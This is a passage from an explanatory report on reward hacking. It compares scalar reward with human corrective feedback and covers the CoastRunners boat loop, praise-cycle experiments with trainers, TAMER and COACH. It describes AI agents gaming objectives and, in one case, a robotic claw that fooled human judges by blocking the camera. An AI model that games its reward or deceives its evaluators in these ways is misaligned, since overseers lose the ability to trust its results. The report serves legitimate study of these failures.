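# Human corrective feedback versus scalar reward as a defense against specification gaming

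## What are specification gaming, scalar reward and corrective feedback?

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective without achieving what its designers intended. Many researchers call it reward hacking, and this report uses the two terms interchangeably. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare it to a student who gets good marks by copying a classmate's homework but learns nothing. They had by then collected around 60 examples from AI research. One remedy is to write a better objective. Another is to have a person watch the agent and correct it by commenting on single actions, taking over the controls, pushing a robot's arm, showing the right move or editing a text. It is an open question whether an agent that learns from such corrections has fewer ways to cheat than one trained to maximise a score, or whether it ends up exploiting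 the person who corrects it.

### Rewards, returns and proxies

Much of the research on gaming concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The program is the agent. At each step it is in some state (for a boat in a racing game: its position, its heading, where the other boats are) and chooses an action, such as steering left. The rule by which it chooses an action in each state is its policy, and a policy may include chance, for instance steering left seven times in ten. After each action the agent receives a reward. Mathematicians call a single number a scalar, hence the term scalar reward for one number per step or per episode that the agent learns to maximise in total. That total is the return:

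G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next step, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later reward counts relative to immediate reward. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. At γ = 0 it adds nothing, so the agent considers only the immediate reward. Researchers call such an agent myopic. When outcomes depend on chance, training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over many runs.

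The rule that assigns the reward is nearly always a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what people actually want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of a proxy going wrong. OpenAI's researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players mostly try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

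The learning algorithm worked correctly. The return counted targets, and the lagoon never ran out of them. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way* that the score and the course together caused the problem, because the agent would probably not have learned to circle if there had been no lagoon or if the targets had been in slightly different places. A designer who reads only the reward rule may therefore see nothing wrong with it.

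Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this kind of failure into a formal definition. They compare two reward functions, the proxy and the true reward, over a set of policies. A proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. It is hackable if the set contains any two policies, π and π′, such that

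J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the expected return of a policy. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy pays only for the attic. Then cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the second plan twice as highly. This proxy is hackable. If the proxy pays for the attic and the bedroom and ignores only the kitchen, no two cleaning plans come out in opposite orders, and the proxy is unhackable.

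That reassurance fails once policies can be random. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic and the kitchen (proxy 1, true value 2), while another always cleans the attic and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the bedroom (on average, proxy 1.5, true value 1.5). The proxy now ranks the worse robot higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning it gives every policy the same value. Over a finite set of policies, however, some non-trivial unhackable pair always exists.

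The definition is strict because it requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training will ever find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the practical conclusion. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) proposes an alternative that judges a proxy relative to a distribution of behaviours. Still, the theorem covers rewards that come from people, because a reward model (a learned function that predicts human judgements and then serves as the reward) is also a proxy.

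Current models still game their tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested mostly 2025 models and found that every one gamed its task in most of the eight settings, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate by 32 to 170 per cent in four pairs of open models. In newer tests by the security company Gray Swan, the rate ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (TechRadar, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*) to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Fakti.bg, *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*).

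### The kinds of human signal

People can give an agent many kinds of feedback besides a score. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and classified feedback along nine dimensions, two of which matter most here. The first is intent, which is whether a person evaluates what the agent did or instructs it in what to do. The second is whether the feedback stands alone or refers to something else. A rating evaluates one piece of behaviour by itself, while a comparison evaluates two side by side. A demonstration instructs from scratch, while a correction instructs by reference to something the agent has just done. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the same pairing.

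Evaluative feedback is a human judgement that an action was good or bad, with no indication of what the agent should have done. Corrective feedback identifies a particular error and usually shows or implies the better behaviour. In this report, the person who gives either kind is the "corrector", though researchers studying agents that learn from praise and blame often use the term "trainer".

| Signal | Example | What the learner can conclude | What stays open |
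|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Two stars out of five for a tidied room | How good the behaviour was on this person's scale | Which part was bad, and what would be better |
| Comparison | Picking the better of two video clips | One behaviour beats the other | By how much, and whether either is acceptable |
| Comment on an action | "Careful with that!" as a robot lifts a glass | This action, in this situation, was bad | Usually, what to do instead |
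| Takeover | A supervisor seizes the wheel | Trouble was near, and these actions lead away from it | Which earlier action caused the trouble |
| Demonstrated fix | The right move, shown in a situation the agent got itself into | What to do there | How far the lesson extends |
| Physical push | A hand moves a robot's arm lower | The direction in which the motion should change | The reason for the push |
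| Written edit | A rewritten sentence in a model's draft | Which words to replace, and with what | The rule behind the change |

The kinds of corrective feedback can overlap. *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, a 2021 paper on robot learning, describes HG-DAgger, a method in which the human teacher decides when to intervene and steers the robot back from unsafe situations. Each intervention is a takeover, and the teacher's actions during it are also demonstrated fixes.

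How much a learner can infer from a signal depends on what it assumes the person could have done instead. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) build a general theory on this point in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat every signal as a choice from a set of options, map each option to robot behaviour, and assume that people are more likely to choose an option the better they judge the resulting behaviour to be. The learner then infers which objectives would make that choice likely. For example, a person who switches a robot off could have let it continue, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do.

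Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a room with a rug in it, without knowing how its owner feels about walking on the rug, dirtying the rug or reaching the far side. The owner is shown two paths that reach the far side and picks the one that avoids the rug. This choice rules out every objective on which walking on the rug is good, but it leaves open whether reaching the far side matters. A full demonstration is more informative, because the owner could also have shown paths that never reach the far side or that graze the rug. The robot learns about as much about the rug from a push in mid-course as from a demonstration, but it learns nothing about the destination, because every path that a push could have produced ends in the same place. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the person's options are often implicit, and a robot that is wrong about what the person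 could have done will draw wrong conclusions from what they did.

More informative signals also require more of the person giving them. Scoring a finished task only requires recognising a good result, whereas correcting single steps requires knowing roughly how to do the task. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) count it as a limitation that users who give demonstrations or step-by-step judgements must work out which actions lead to success, and they note that agents following such guidance typically do not get far beyond human performance.

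### Three questions to ask of any method

The type of signal does not settle how exposed a method is to gaming. Two systems can collect identical corrections and put them to entirely different uses. For any method it helps to ask:

1. What information does the signal carry?
2. Does the learner imitate the signal, use it to infer an objective, or maximise it?
3. Does the learner gain by changing what the human will say next?

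The table above mostly answers the question about information. A score of 40 is the same number whether it comes from a lap of the lagoon or from a stretch of racing as intended. A comment or a takeover at the lagoon's entrance distinguishes the two.

How the learner uses the signal matters just as much. An imitator treats the human's action as the right answer for that situation and adjusts its policy to match. It has no running total to inflate, though it can copy badly or copy mistakes. A learner that infers an objective, as in the rug example, usually then optimises that objective, and can exploit any errors in it like flaws in any other proxy. Skalse and colleagues suggest for this reason that learned reward functions may serve better as aids to training a policy than as specifications to optimise. A learner that directly maximises a person's feedback can exploit it as the boat exploited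 the game's score.

If the rewards r₁, r₂ and so on in the formula for return come from a person, an agent can gain by influencing that person. Any action now that makes the person more generous later raises the return, whether or not the agent has earned the generosity. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that satisfies its users by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. A myopic learner gains nothing from such later effects, because the later terms in its return are zero. It can still gain from an action that looks better than it is when the person judges it.

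### When a number is a correction

Corrective feedback and scalar reward overlap, since two of the most-discussed methods for learning from a human trainer, TAMER and COACH, both receive numbers. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, describe people training an agent with "scalar reward signals". MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, which introduced COACH, also have trainers give positive and negative numbers while the agent acts. The two methods differ from ordinary reinforcement learning in how they interpret these numbers. TAMER's learner predicts the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest predicted immediate feedback. COACH treats the feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action was than the current policy's average behaviour in that situation. MacGlashan and colleagues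 argue that human feedback works better as a comment on behaviour than as a quantity to maximise, partly because agents that maximise it often fall into positive cycles, which are loops of actions that return the agent to where it started with a net gain in reward.

A third method interprets the teacher's number as a direction for changing the action, with no praise or blame. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2018) uses an unrelated algorithm that is also called COACH, short for COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans. The teacher also sends −1, 0 or 1 for each part of the action, but −1 means "less of this" and 1 means "more". If a car accelerates too hard, the teacher sends −1 for acceleration, the program subtracts a fixed amount from what the car did, and the policy learns the result as the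 right answer.

A −1 can be interpreted as a loss to weigh against future gains, a judgment that the action was bad, a judgment that it was worse than the agent's usual standard, or an instruction to ease off. Whether a method counts as correction or scalar reward therefore depends partly on how the signal is interpreted. But interpretation can't supply information that the signal doesn't contain. For example, an agent that receives a −1 for a paragraph can't work out from that score the sentence an editor would have written instead.

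### Two rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that corrections leave fewer opportunities for gaming than a score does. A person who sees the boat turn into the lagoon for a second lap knows at once that something is wrong, even without a rule against it, and can correct the agent before the behavior becomes a habit. OpenAI suggested in 2016 that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have kept the agent from going in circles, and that an agent that learned from human demonstrations would have headed for the finish because nearly all human players do. If the hypothesis is right, agents trained on corrections should game their tasks less than agents trained on a score for the same task, and the difference should be largest where the exploit is easy to see.

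The other hypothesis is that the agent learns to game the corrector instead. A person's judgement is also a measurable proxy for what people want, and it has its own weaknesses. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which people judged from a single camera view whether a robotic claw had grasped an object. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. If so, corrections close only the loopholes that the corrector can see, and may even reward the agent for exploiting the others.

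Both hypotheses could be true of the same agent, which might stop circling the lagoon and start hiding its mistakes. An experiment can distinguish between them only if it measures actual task performance separately from the corrector's approval.

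## What happens when an agent maximises a person's praise and blame?

The simplest way to train an agent on human judgement is to let a person supply the reward and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. The agent then adds up praise and blame as the boat in CoastRunners added up targets. This works only if people give praise the way a sound scoring rule awards points. But Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) found in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* that people also give rewards to steer what the agent does next.

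A companion paper with the same main title, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, describes how 18 people trained Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie ran a standard reinforcement learning program with a discount factor of 0.75. The trainers could send any number from −1 to 1 at any moment and attach it to an object such as the mixing bowl. All but one taught the task successfully, but not in the way the program was designed for.

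On average, 69.8 per cent of a trainer's rewards were positive. Most trainers gave mostly praise even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still making many mistakes, so the imbalance was not only due to her improvement, as Thomaz and colleagues had first suspected. Some trainers said in interviews that they expected her to learn better from encouragement. Others may have stopped giving blame because the program did not visibly react to it.

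The trainers also rewarded actions the robot had not yet taken. Although the instructions described the messages as feedback, 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded the empty bowl or baking tray while it was still on the shelf, which can only have meant "use this next". The program could not interpret the messages that way and treated them as ordinary reward. When Thomaz and Breazeal modified the robot to use guidance, it learned significantly better on several measures.

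In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) reanalysed earlier sessions in which 27 people had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 had taught a simulated car to climb a hill. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more praise than blame in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the trainers of the eight Tetris agents that could not clear ten lines a game gave more praise than blame.

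### Loops that pay

If feedback is positive on balance, an agent that maximises its total feedback has a reason to prolong the lesson. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this problem using a pigeon that gets food for each step towards a button. If the pigeon treats the food as a comment on its behaviour, it learns that the button is worth reaching. If it is only trying to collect food, stepping away also becomes valuable, because it can then step towards the button and be fed again.

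This is a positive cycle, like the boat's laps of the lagoon in CoastRunners. When the reward comes from a human trainer, the agent can exploit it without fooling anyone. The trainer sees every step and judges each one honestly, and the exploit arises only because the agent maximises the sum of those judgments.

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed a task to test whether people give feedback that contains such loops. A cartoon dog stands on a grid of nine tiles. A path runs up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the four tiles at the bottom right are a flower garden. The participant has to teach the dog to reach the house along the path without entering the garden. After each move, the participant gives feedback on a sliding scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through a scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and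 praise (+0.5) to a few treats (+1).

In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 single moves, which together covered every possible step on the grid. Each move was made by a different dog, so no one was reacting to a dog's record. Ho and colleagues then added up the scores each person had given to the moves in one six-step loop. In this loop, the dog goes up the path, turns along the top, turns down into the garden just before the house, and crosses the garden to where it began. The dog never reaches the house, and it tramples the flowers on every lap. The loop's total score averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 participants.

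The participants understood what the dog would like. About nine in ten said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, which is roughly what the loop gives it.

### The loop in numbers

Suppose that the dog is on the tile next to the house. Going in pays +1 and ends the episode. Turning back costs two steps through the garden at −0.5 each and then earns four steps at +0.5 each, for leaving the garden and walking up the path again. That brings the dog back to the same tile, so it can repeat the lap for ever. Each lap makes a profit of 1 before discounting. With a discount factor γ, the return from looping for ever is

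V = [−0.5(1 + γ) + 0.5(γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵)] / (1 − γ⁶).

The numerator is the value of one lap. Dividing it by 1 − γ⁶ adds the discounted value of all later laps, each of which starts six steps after the one before. At γ = 0.99, one lap is worth 0.936 and the whole series is worth 0.936 / 0.0585, or about 16.0.

| Discount factor | Going into the house | Turning back | Better choice for the agent |
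|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 (only the first step counts) | Go in |
| 0.9 | 1 | about 0.95 | Go in, by a small margin |
| 0.99 | 1 | about 16.0 | Loop for ever |
| 1 | 1 | grows without limit | Loop for ever |

Above a discount factor (γ) of about 0.903, repeating the loop is worth more to the agent than going in, unless the trainer raises the reward for going in. At γ = 0.99, that reward would have to exceed 16, but the scale's maximum is 1. At γ = 1, no finite reward is enough. Even a single lap can benefit the agent. At γ = 0.99, walking one lap and then going in is worth about 1.88, compared with 1 for going straight in.

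Some people's feedback is even easier to exploit. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants by their pattern of answers, they found two large groups of 17 each. One group praised correct moves and punished wrong ones. The other group, whom they call state trainers, judged only the tile the dog stepped onto, so they praised any step onto the path, even one away from the house. Twelve of these 17 had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so most of them knew the goal. With a state trainer, the dog can skip the garden and pace back and forth on the path. At +0.5 a step and γ = 0.99, pacing earns a discounted total of 50. Only one of the 39 participants gave feedback suited to a learner that maximises reward.

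### Do teachers close the loop?

A teacher who judges isolated moves by 24 different dogs cannot see a loop develop, so the second experiment gave each of 37 people one dog to train over eight game days. The dog followed a script in which its moves improved regardless of the feedback and were perfect on days six and seven. On day eight the dog walked the six-step loop. It earned less than before, +0.67 on average, but 24 of the 37 still gave it a positive total. Praise for correct steps had been shrinking since day three without reaching zero, which suggests that some teachers were weaning the dog off rewards.

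*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports a follow-up experiment that gave participants longer to wean the dog off praise. The dog was scripted to behave perfectly for seven days before it began the loop. The average net feedback for the loop from 41 new participants was +0.19, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Patient teaching can thus make this loop unrewarding, although participants still praised the intermediate steps and other rewarding loops may have remained. But an agent that was already collecting praise by looping might never behave perfectly for a week.

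The follow-up also dealt with the objection that a scale running from shocks to praise mixes physical incentives with messages. Ho and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 80 people. Half could give only physical responses (shock, tap, rub, biscuit), and half could give only scoldings and praise. Positive cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of 40 people in the first group and 35 of 40 in the second.

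The most direct test used game dogs that learned from people's feedback. In each of three studies, 180 people trained a learner for ten game days of at most ten steps each. Some learners maximised the feedback. Others treated it as evidence of which behaviour the teacher wanted, so praise meant "this is the right move here" and had no value in itself. People taught both kinds to stay on the path. They also taught the second kind to go into the house, but often failed to teach this to the feedback maximisers, which stayed on the path and collected praise. One study replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet, and the pattern was the same.

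Two details from these studies bear on gaming in general. First, learners that were better at maximising reward tended to do worse at the task. Learners that planned ahead using a map of the grid were harder to teach than those that worked by trial and error, because the planners found the loops more reliably. Ho and colleagues point out that the trial-and-error learners did better only because they maximised reward less well. Second, the teachers didn't adapt to being exploited. They cut their rewards for intermediate steps no more when the learner was exploiting those rewards than when it wasn't, and in one study they rewarded the planners slightly more for these steps.

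The learners were teachable. In simulations, a fixed set of rewards that gave a large reward for going into the house and punished every backward step trained all of them within the ten days. People do not teach like that unprompted, and doing so would also be hard in anything larger than a nine-tile garden. As Ho and colleagues argued in 2017, a trainer who wants to block every loop must foresee each way back to a rewarded step and punish it enough to cancel the gain, and the number of such ways grows with the task. Teaching through reward has another weakness, because a child who shares her toys only to earn her father's praise has no reason to share when he is out of the room.

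### Turning the discount factor up and down

If adding up future praise causes the problem, an agent with a lower discount factor, which gives less weight to future reward, should have less of it. Knox and Stone (2014) tested this in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They noticed that earlier researchers had avoided the problem without identifying it. Programmers who write their own reward functions rarely use a discount factor below 0.9. Systems that learned from human reward had mostly used values from 0.7 to 0.9, and TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, used 0. One apparent exception used 0.99 but took a step every five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13 per cent of its value.

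Their first test reused the feedback of the 19 people who had taught the car to climb the hill. They built a model to predict each person's feedback, then had a new agent maximise the predictions at discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, all 19 agents ended up failing to reach the top within the 400 steps allowed, while at γ = 0.99, 18 of them reached it. Yet all 19 collected more predicted praise at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Many of the agents at γ = 1 drove well at first and then got much worse, and the five that Knox and Stone watched were all going round in a circuit. The agents had hacked the models of human approval, which were hackable proxies by Skalse and colleagues' definition.

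However, the 19 trainers had originally taught an agent with a discount factor of 0, and might have given different feedback to an agent that looked further ahead. The second test removed this doubt by collecting feedback while each robot was learning, with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. People recruited online taught a small robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. They pressed one key for reward (+1) and another for punishment (−1).

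The robot ran an algorithm called VI-TAMER, which combines TAMER's running prediction of the trainer's feedback with value iteration. Value iteration is a standard planning method that repeatedly recalculates how much return each square can lead to. VI-TAMER updated every square in the maze about 40 times for each move the robot made, so the robot was nearly always doing the best thing possible according to the feedback so far. Any failure therefore had to come from the objective rather than from poor optimisation.

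Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Compared with a discount factor of 0, the drop could have been due to chance at 0.7, was statistically significant at 0.9 and was very large at 1. Knox and Stone then searched each trainer's predicted feedback for loops with a positive total. They found at least one in 35 of 42 cases, or 83.3 per cent (the figure is 86.6 per cent in the article's earlier preview of the results).

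Unlike the dog trainers, these trainers seemed to adapt. At γ = 0 all of them gave more reward than punishment, but at 0.99 and above most gave more punishment. One trainer, whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. The sessions were longer than those with the dogs, up to 300 steps rather than 100, which may have given people more time to notice the problem. Still, half of the trainers who mostly punished left a positive cycle somewhere in the maze. At high discount factors, the successful robots had received the least praise relative to blame, although one would expect good learners to receive more.

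An obvious remedy is to give only punishment, so that the robot hurries to the goal to escape it. This works as long as reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. Knox and Stone later added a pit that also ended the episode and was closer to the start than the goal. A robot that receives only punishment will then tend to jump into the pit.

### Removing the end of the episode

Reaching the goal in these tasks is a kind of penalty, because the agent can then earn no more praise. Knox and Stone's alternative remedy was to let the agent keep earning praise after it reaches the goal. In the continuing version of the maze, a robot that reaches the water goes straight back to the start, and the rewards from its next run count towards its return. The trainer sees much the same thing as before, but finishing now gives the robot a chance to earn more praise.

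In the dog example, going into the house would still earn +1, but it would also put the dog back at the start of the path, three praised steps from the door. At γ = 0.99, repeating the correct route for ever is worth about 62.7, compared with 16.0 for the loop through the garden and 50 for pacing on the path. A general surplus of praise also stops mattering, because adding the same amount to the reward for every step of a task that never ends raises the value of all behaviours equally. But a loop that gives more reward per step than the correct route would still be worth more.

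With 107 participants, the continuing version gave similar success rates at every discount factor below 1, with the highest rate of complete success at 0.99. Knox and Stone describe this as the first time an agent learned successfully from human reward while giving real weight to the distant future.

The fix is only partial because it relies on the agent planning over the whole maze. In larger problems an agent can't consider every possible state, and most algorithms focus on states close to where they are. Knox and Stone built a variant of VI-TAMER that does this. In the continuing maze it took 272 steps on average to reach the water for the first time, against 93 for the original. They again attribute this to the surplus of praise. Squares the robot has visited have positive values and unvisited squares are still at zero, so the robot keeps returning to squares where it has already been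 praised. This keeps it from getting near enough to the water for the trainer to praise the steps that matter. In the continuing version of the hill-climbing task, a learner with the same local bias performed better than in the episodic version, but its performance still fell as the discount factor rose above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

In the episodic version of the pit experiment, the weaker planner surprisingly reached the goal more often than the stronger one. This is consistent with the results for the dogs. An agent that pursues the wrong objective badly can do less harm than one that pursues it well.

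All of this evidence comes from small grids and simple games, and Knox and Stone warn that changing the interface, instructions or task might change the results. But the main finding held whether trainers used two keys or a sliding scale, and whether they watched the agent learn or judged single moves.

### What a myopic learner gives up

Setting the discount factor to 0 removes the loop, because the dog immediately loses 0.5 when it turns back. It also makes learning much simpler, because the agent only has to predict the feedback for its next action.

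The drawback of myopia is that the trainer has to teach every step. Suppose the owner rewards the dog only for going into the house. A dog with a high discount factor can work backwards from that one reward and value each tile by how close it is to the door. A myopic dog learns what to do only on the last tile and has no preference on the others. Its owner has to show approval on each tile of the path, and do so again if the path moves. Myopia also doesn't fix feedback that carries the wrong information. If a state trainer praises steps towards the house and steps away from it equally, a myopic dog has no reason to choose one over the other.

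Knox and Stone measured part of this drawback on robots that had already learned the continuing maze. They first placed each robot on ten squares away from the best route. Of the 19 successful robots trained at γ = 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten squares, and robots trained at lower discount factors did so less often. The far-sighted robots may have seen more of those squares during training, which would account for some of the difference. Knox and Stone then blocked the route two squares below the water. Nine of the 19 robots trained at 0.99 found a way round, compared with one of the 14 trained at 0.9 and none of those trained at lower values. The far-sighted robots had learned something about where the water was, instead of a list of moves as the myopic robots had.

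A list of moves is also limited by what the trainer knows. A myopic agent takes the action it expects the trainer to approve of now, so it will not take a shorter route that looks wrong at first. An agent that plans ahead could in principle discover that route and do better than its trainer, although none of these experiments showed this. It would find the route by searching for sequences of actions with a high total reward, which is also how it finds a positive cycle.

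Knox and Stone recommend myopic learning for practical use but consider far-sighted learning from human reward more promising for research. MONA, a more recent method for training language models, is deliberately myopic in a similar way, rewarding individual steps according to an overseer's approval of them.

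## How do TAMER and COACH interpret feedback, and what does that prevent?

TAMER predicts how the trainer would rate each action, while COACH keeps no ratings and makes an action more likely after praise and less likely after blame. Neither method treats praise and blame as points to collect. Because they use feedback differently, they also differ in how they react when a trainer's standards change and in how they avoid the praise loops of the dog's garden.

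### How TAMER learns

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) present TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). They assume that the trainer has already considered an action's future consequences when giving feedback. Someone who sees a Tetris piece land badly can foresee the trouble and will give negative feedback immediately, long before the game is lost. TAMER treats that feedback as a label on that one move, so learning from a trainer becomes supervised learning, in which a program fits a function to labelled examples, as a spam filter does.

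The function is Ĥ(s, a), a prediction of the feedback that the trainer would give for action a in state s. At every step the program does three things:

1. It collects the feedback h that has arrived since the last step.
2. If h is not zero, it compares h with its prediction and adjusts the model to shrink the error.
3. It takes the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a).

Silence changes nothing, because a silent trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention.

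It can be hard to tell which action the feedback was for. In Knox and Stone's Tetris game, the agent made less than one move a second, so people could judge each move. In their hill-climbing task, the car chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can react. TAMER therefore divides the feedback among recent actions. The designer assumes a probability distribution for the trainer's reaction time, and each action's share of the credit, c, is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it.

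For the car, Knox and Stone assumed the delay was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If the trainer presses a key just as a step ends, that step's share is 0 because all of it happened within the last 0.15 seconds, which is too recent. The step before it ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds ago. Only 0.10 seconds of it falls within the 0.4-second range, so its share is 0.25. The two steps before that each get 0.375.

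Knox and Stone's model is linear. It describes each state and action by a list of numbers, f, and multiplies each number by a weight. With w for the list of weights and α for the step size, the update is

error = h − w · Σ cₜfₜ

w ← w + α × error × Σ cₜfₜ.

If the model predicts ratings of 0.4, 0 and 0.8 for the three actions that share the credit, its combined prediction is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0 + 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.4. Praise of +1 leaves an error of 0.6, so the program raises its predictions for actions and situations like these.

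The predictions do not have to be accurate, as long as they rank the actions as the trainer would. Knox and Stone also did not need to make the agent experiment at random. A trainer who keeps punishing a bad action eventually pushes its predicted rating below that of some other action, which the agent then tries. This fails when the trainer doesn't know about a good action or can't tell how good it is.

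Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained cars. By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared 65.89 lines on average, while several rival programs had learned nothing. Given thousands of games, the best of those rivals cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Most TAMER trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. The cars also did well early, but a standard reinforcement learning program tuned for longer training caught up after five episodes. In both tasks, Knox and Stone measured game scores separately from the trainers' approval, so the early gains were real improvements at the task.

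Because the learner never adds up later feedback, it also has no reason to walk the dog's praise loops.

### Ratings that depend on the agent's past

Ĥ, TAMER's model of the trainer's feedback, has no input for how well the agent has been doing. If a trainer's rating for the same move changes as the agent improves, the model has to unlearn what it learned from earlier ratings. In 2008, Knox and Stone called human reward a moving target and recommended learning methods that give more weight to recent feedback, but they had not tested how much it changes.

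MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's feedback depends on how well the learner was already doing. They asked people recruited online to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones, and told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. The dog was scripted to show one of these behaviours for two episodes and always the alright behaviour in the third. MacGlashan and colleagues then compared the feedback, given on a scale from −50 to 50, for the first step of the third episode, which was the same for everyone.

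| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog do worse tended to praise the step, and the others tended to punish it. Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as a session goes on, which tiredness could explain, but tiredness can't explain a change from praise to punishment.

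MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that human feedback resembles the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the agent's expected return if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is its expected return if it follows that policy from state s onward.

The experiment is strong evidence against fixed ratings but weaker evidence for the advantage formula. When an alright dog takes its usual step, the advantage is 0, yet participants gave the step −18.3. The ratings after alright and good behaviour also did not differ significantly, although the step was worse than usual only for the good dog. Perhaps people were impatient with a dog that wasn't improving, or compared it with the best path once they had stopped comparing it with a bad dog. The labels they were given may also have increased the differences between ratings.

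The advantage explains why a sensible trainer might praise an action and later punish it. Suppose an agent has three actions, with returns of 0, 5 and 10. V is the average of these returns, weighted by how often the agent takes each action.

| Agent's policy (chance of each action) | V | Advantage of the 0 action | Advantage of the 5 action | Advantage of the 10 action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the worst (90%, 5%, 5%) | 0.75 | −0.75 | +4.25 | +9.25 |
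| Mostly the middle (10%, 80%, 10%) | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Mostly the best (5%, 5%, 90%) | 9.25 | −9.25 | −4.25 | +0.75 |

At first the middle action deserves praise because it is better than what the agent usually does. Once the agent usually takes the best action, the middle one is worse than its usual choice. Praise for the best action fades as the agent adopts it, so the trainer can gradually stop giving it. The agent can also learn from the size of each number how much the choice matters.

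A TAMER learner could misread this feedback. If it learned +4.25 for the middle action early on and the rating for the best action later fell to +0.75, it would go back to the middle action until the trainer punished it. The trainer's ratings rank the three actions correctly at any one moment, but the learner compares ratings from different moments.

### How COACH learns

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) modifies a standard reinforcement learning design that has two components. The actor holds the policy, and the critic estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. In COACH, a person replaces the critic.

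Let π(s, a) be the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and let θ stand for the adjustable numbers inside the policy. After feedback f, the basic update is

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

The gradient, ∇π(s, a), is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction. Without the division by π(s, a), actions the agent takes more often would be updated more.

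If the feedback equals the advantage, these updates on average follow the slope of the expected return that the trainer cares about, and the policy climbs to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. The agent doesn't have to add anything up, because the trainer has already compared the long-term results. The trainer would need to look inside the agent to know its policy exactly, but in practice people estimate it by watching the agent.

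A real-time version has to deal with slow reactions and rare feedback. It uses a delay parameter, d, which is the number of steps the trainer needs to react, and an eligibility trace, e, which is a fading record of recent actions:

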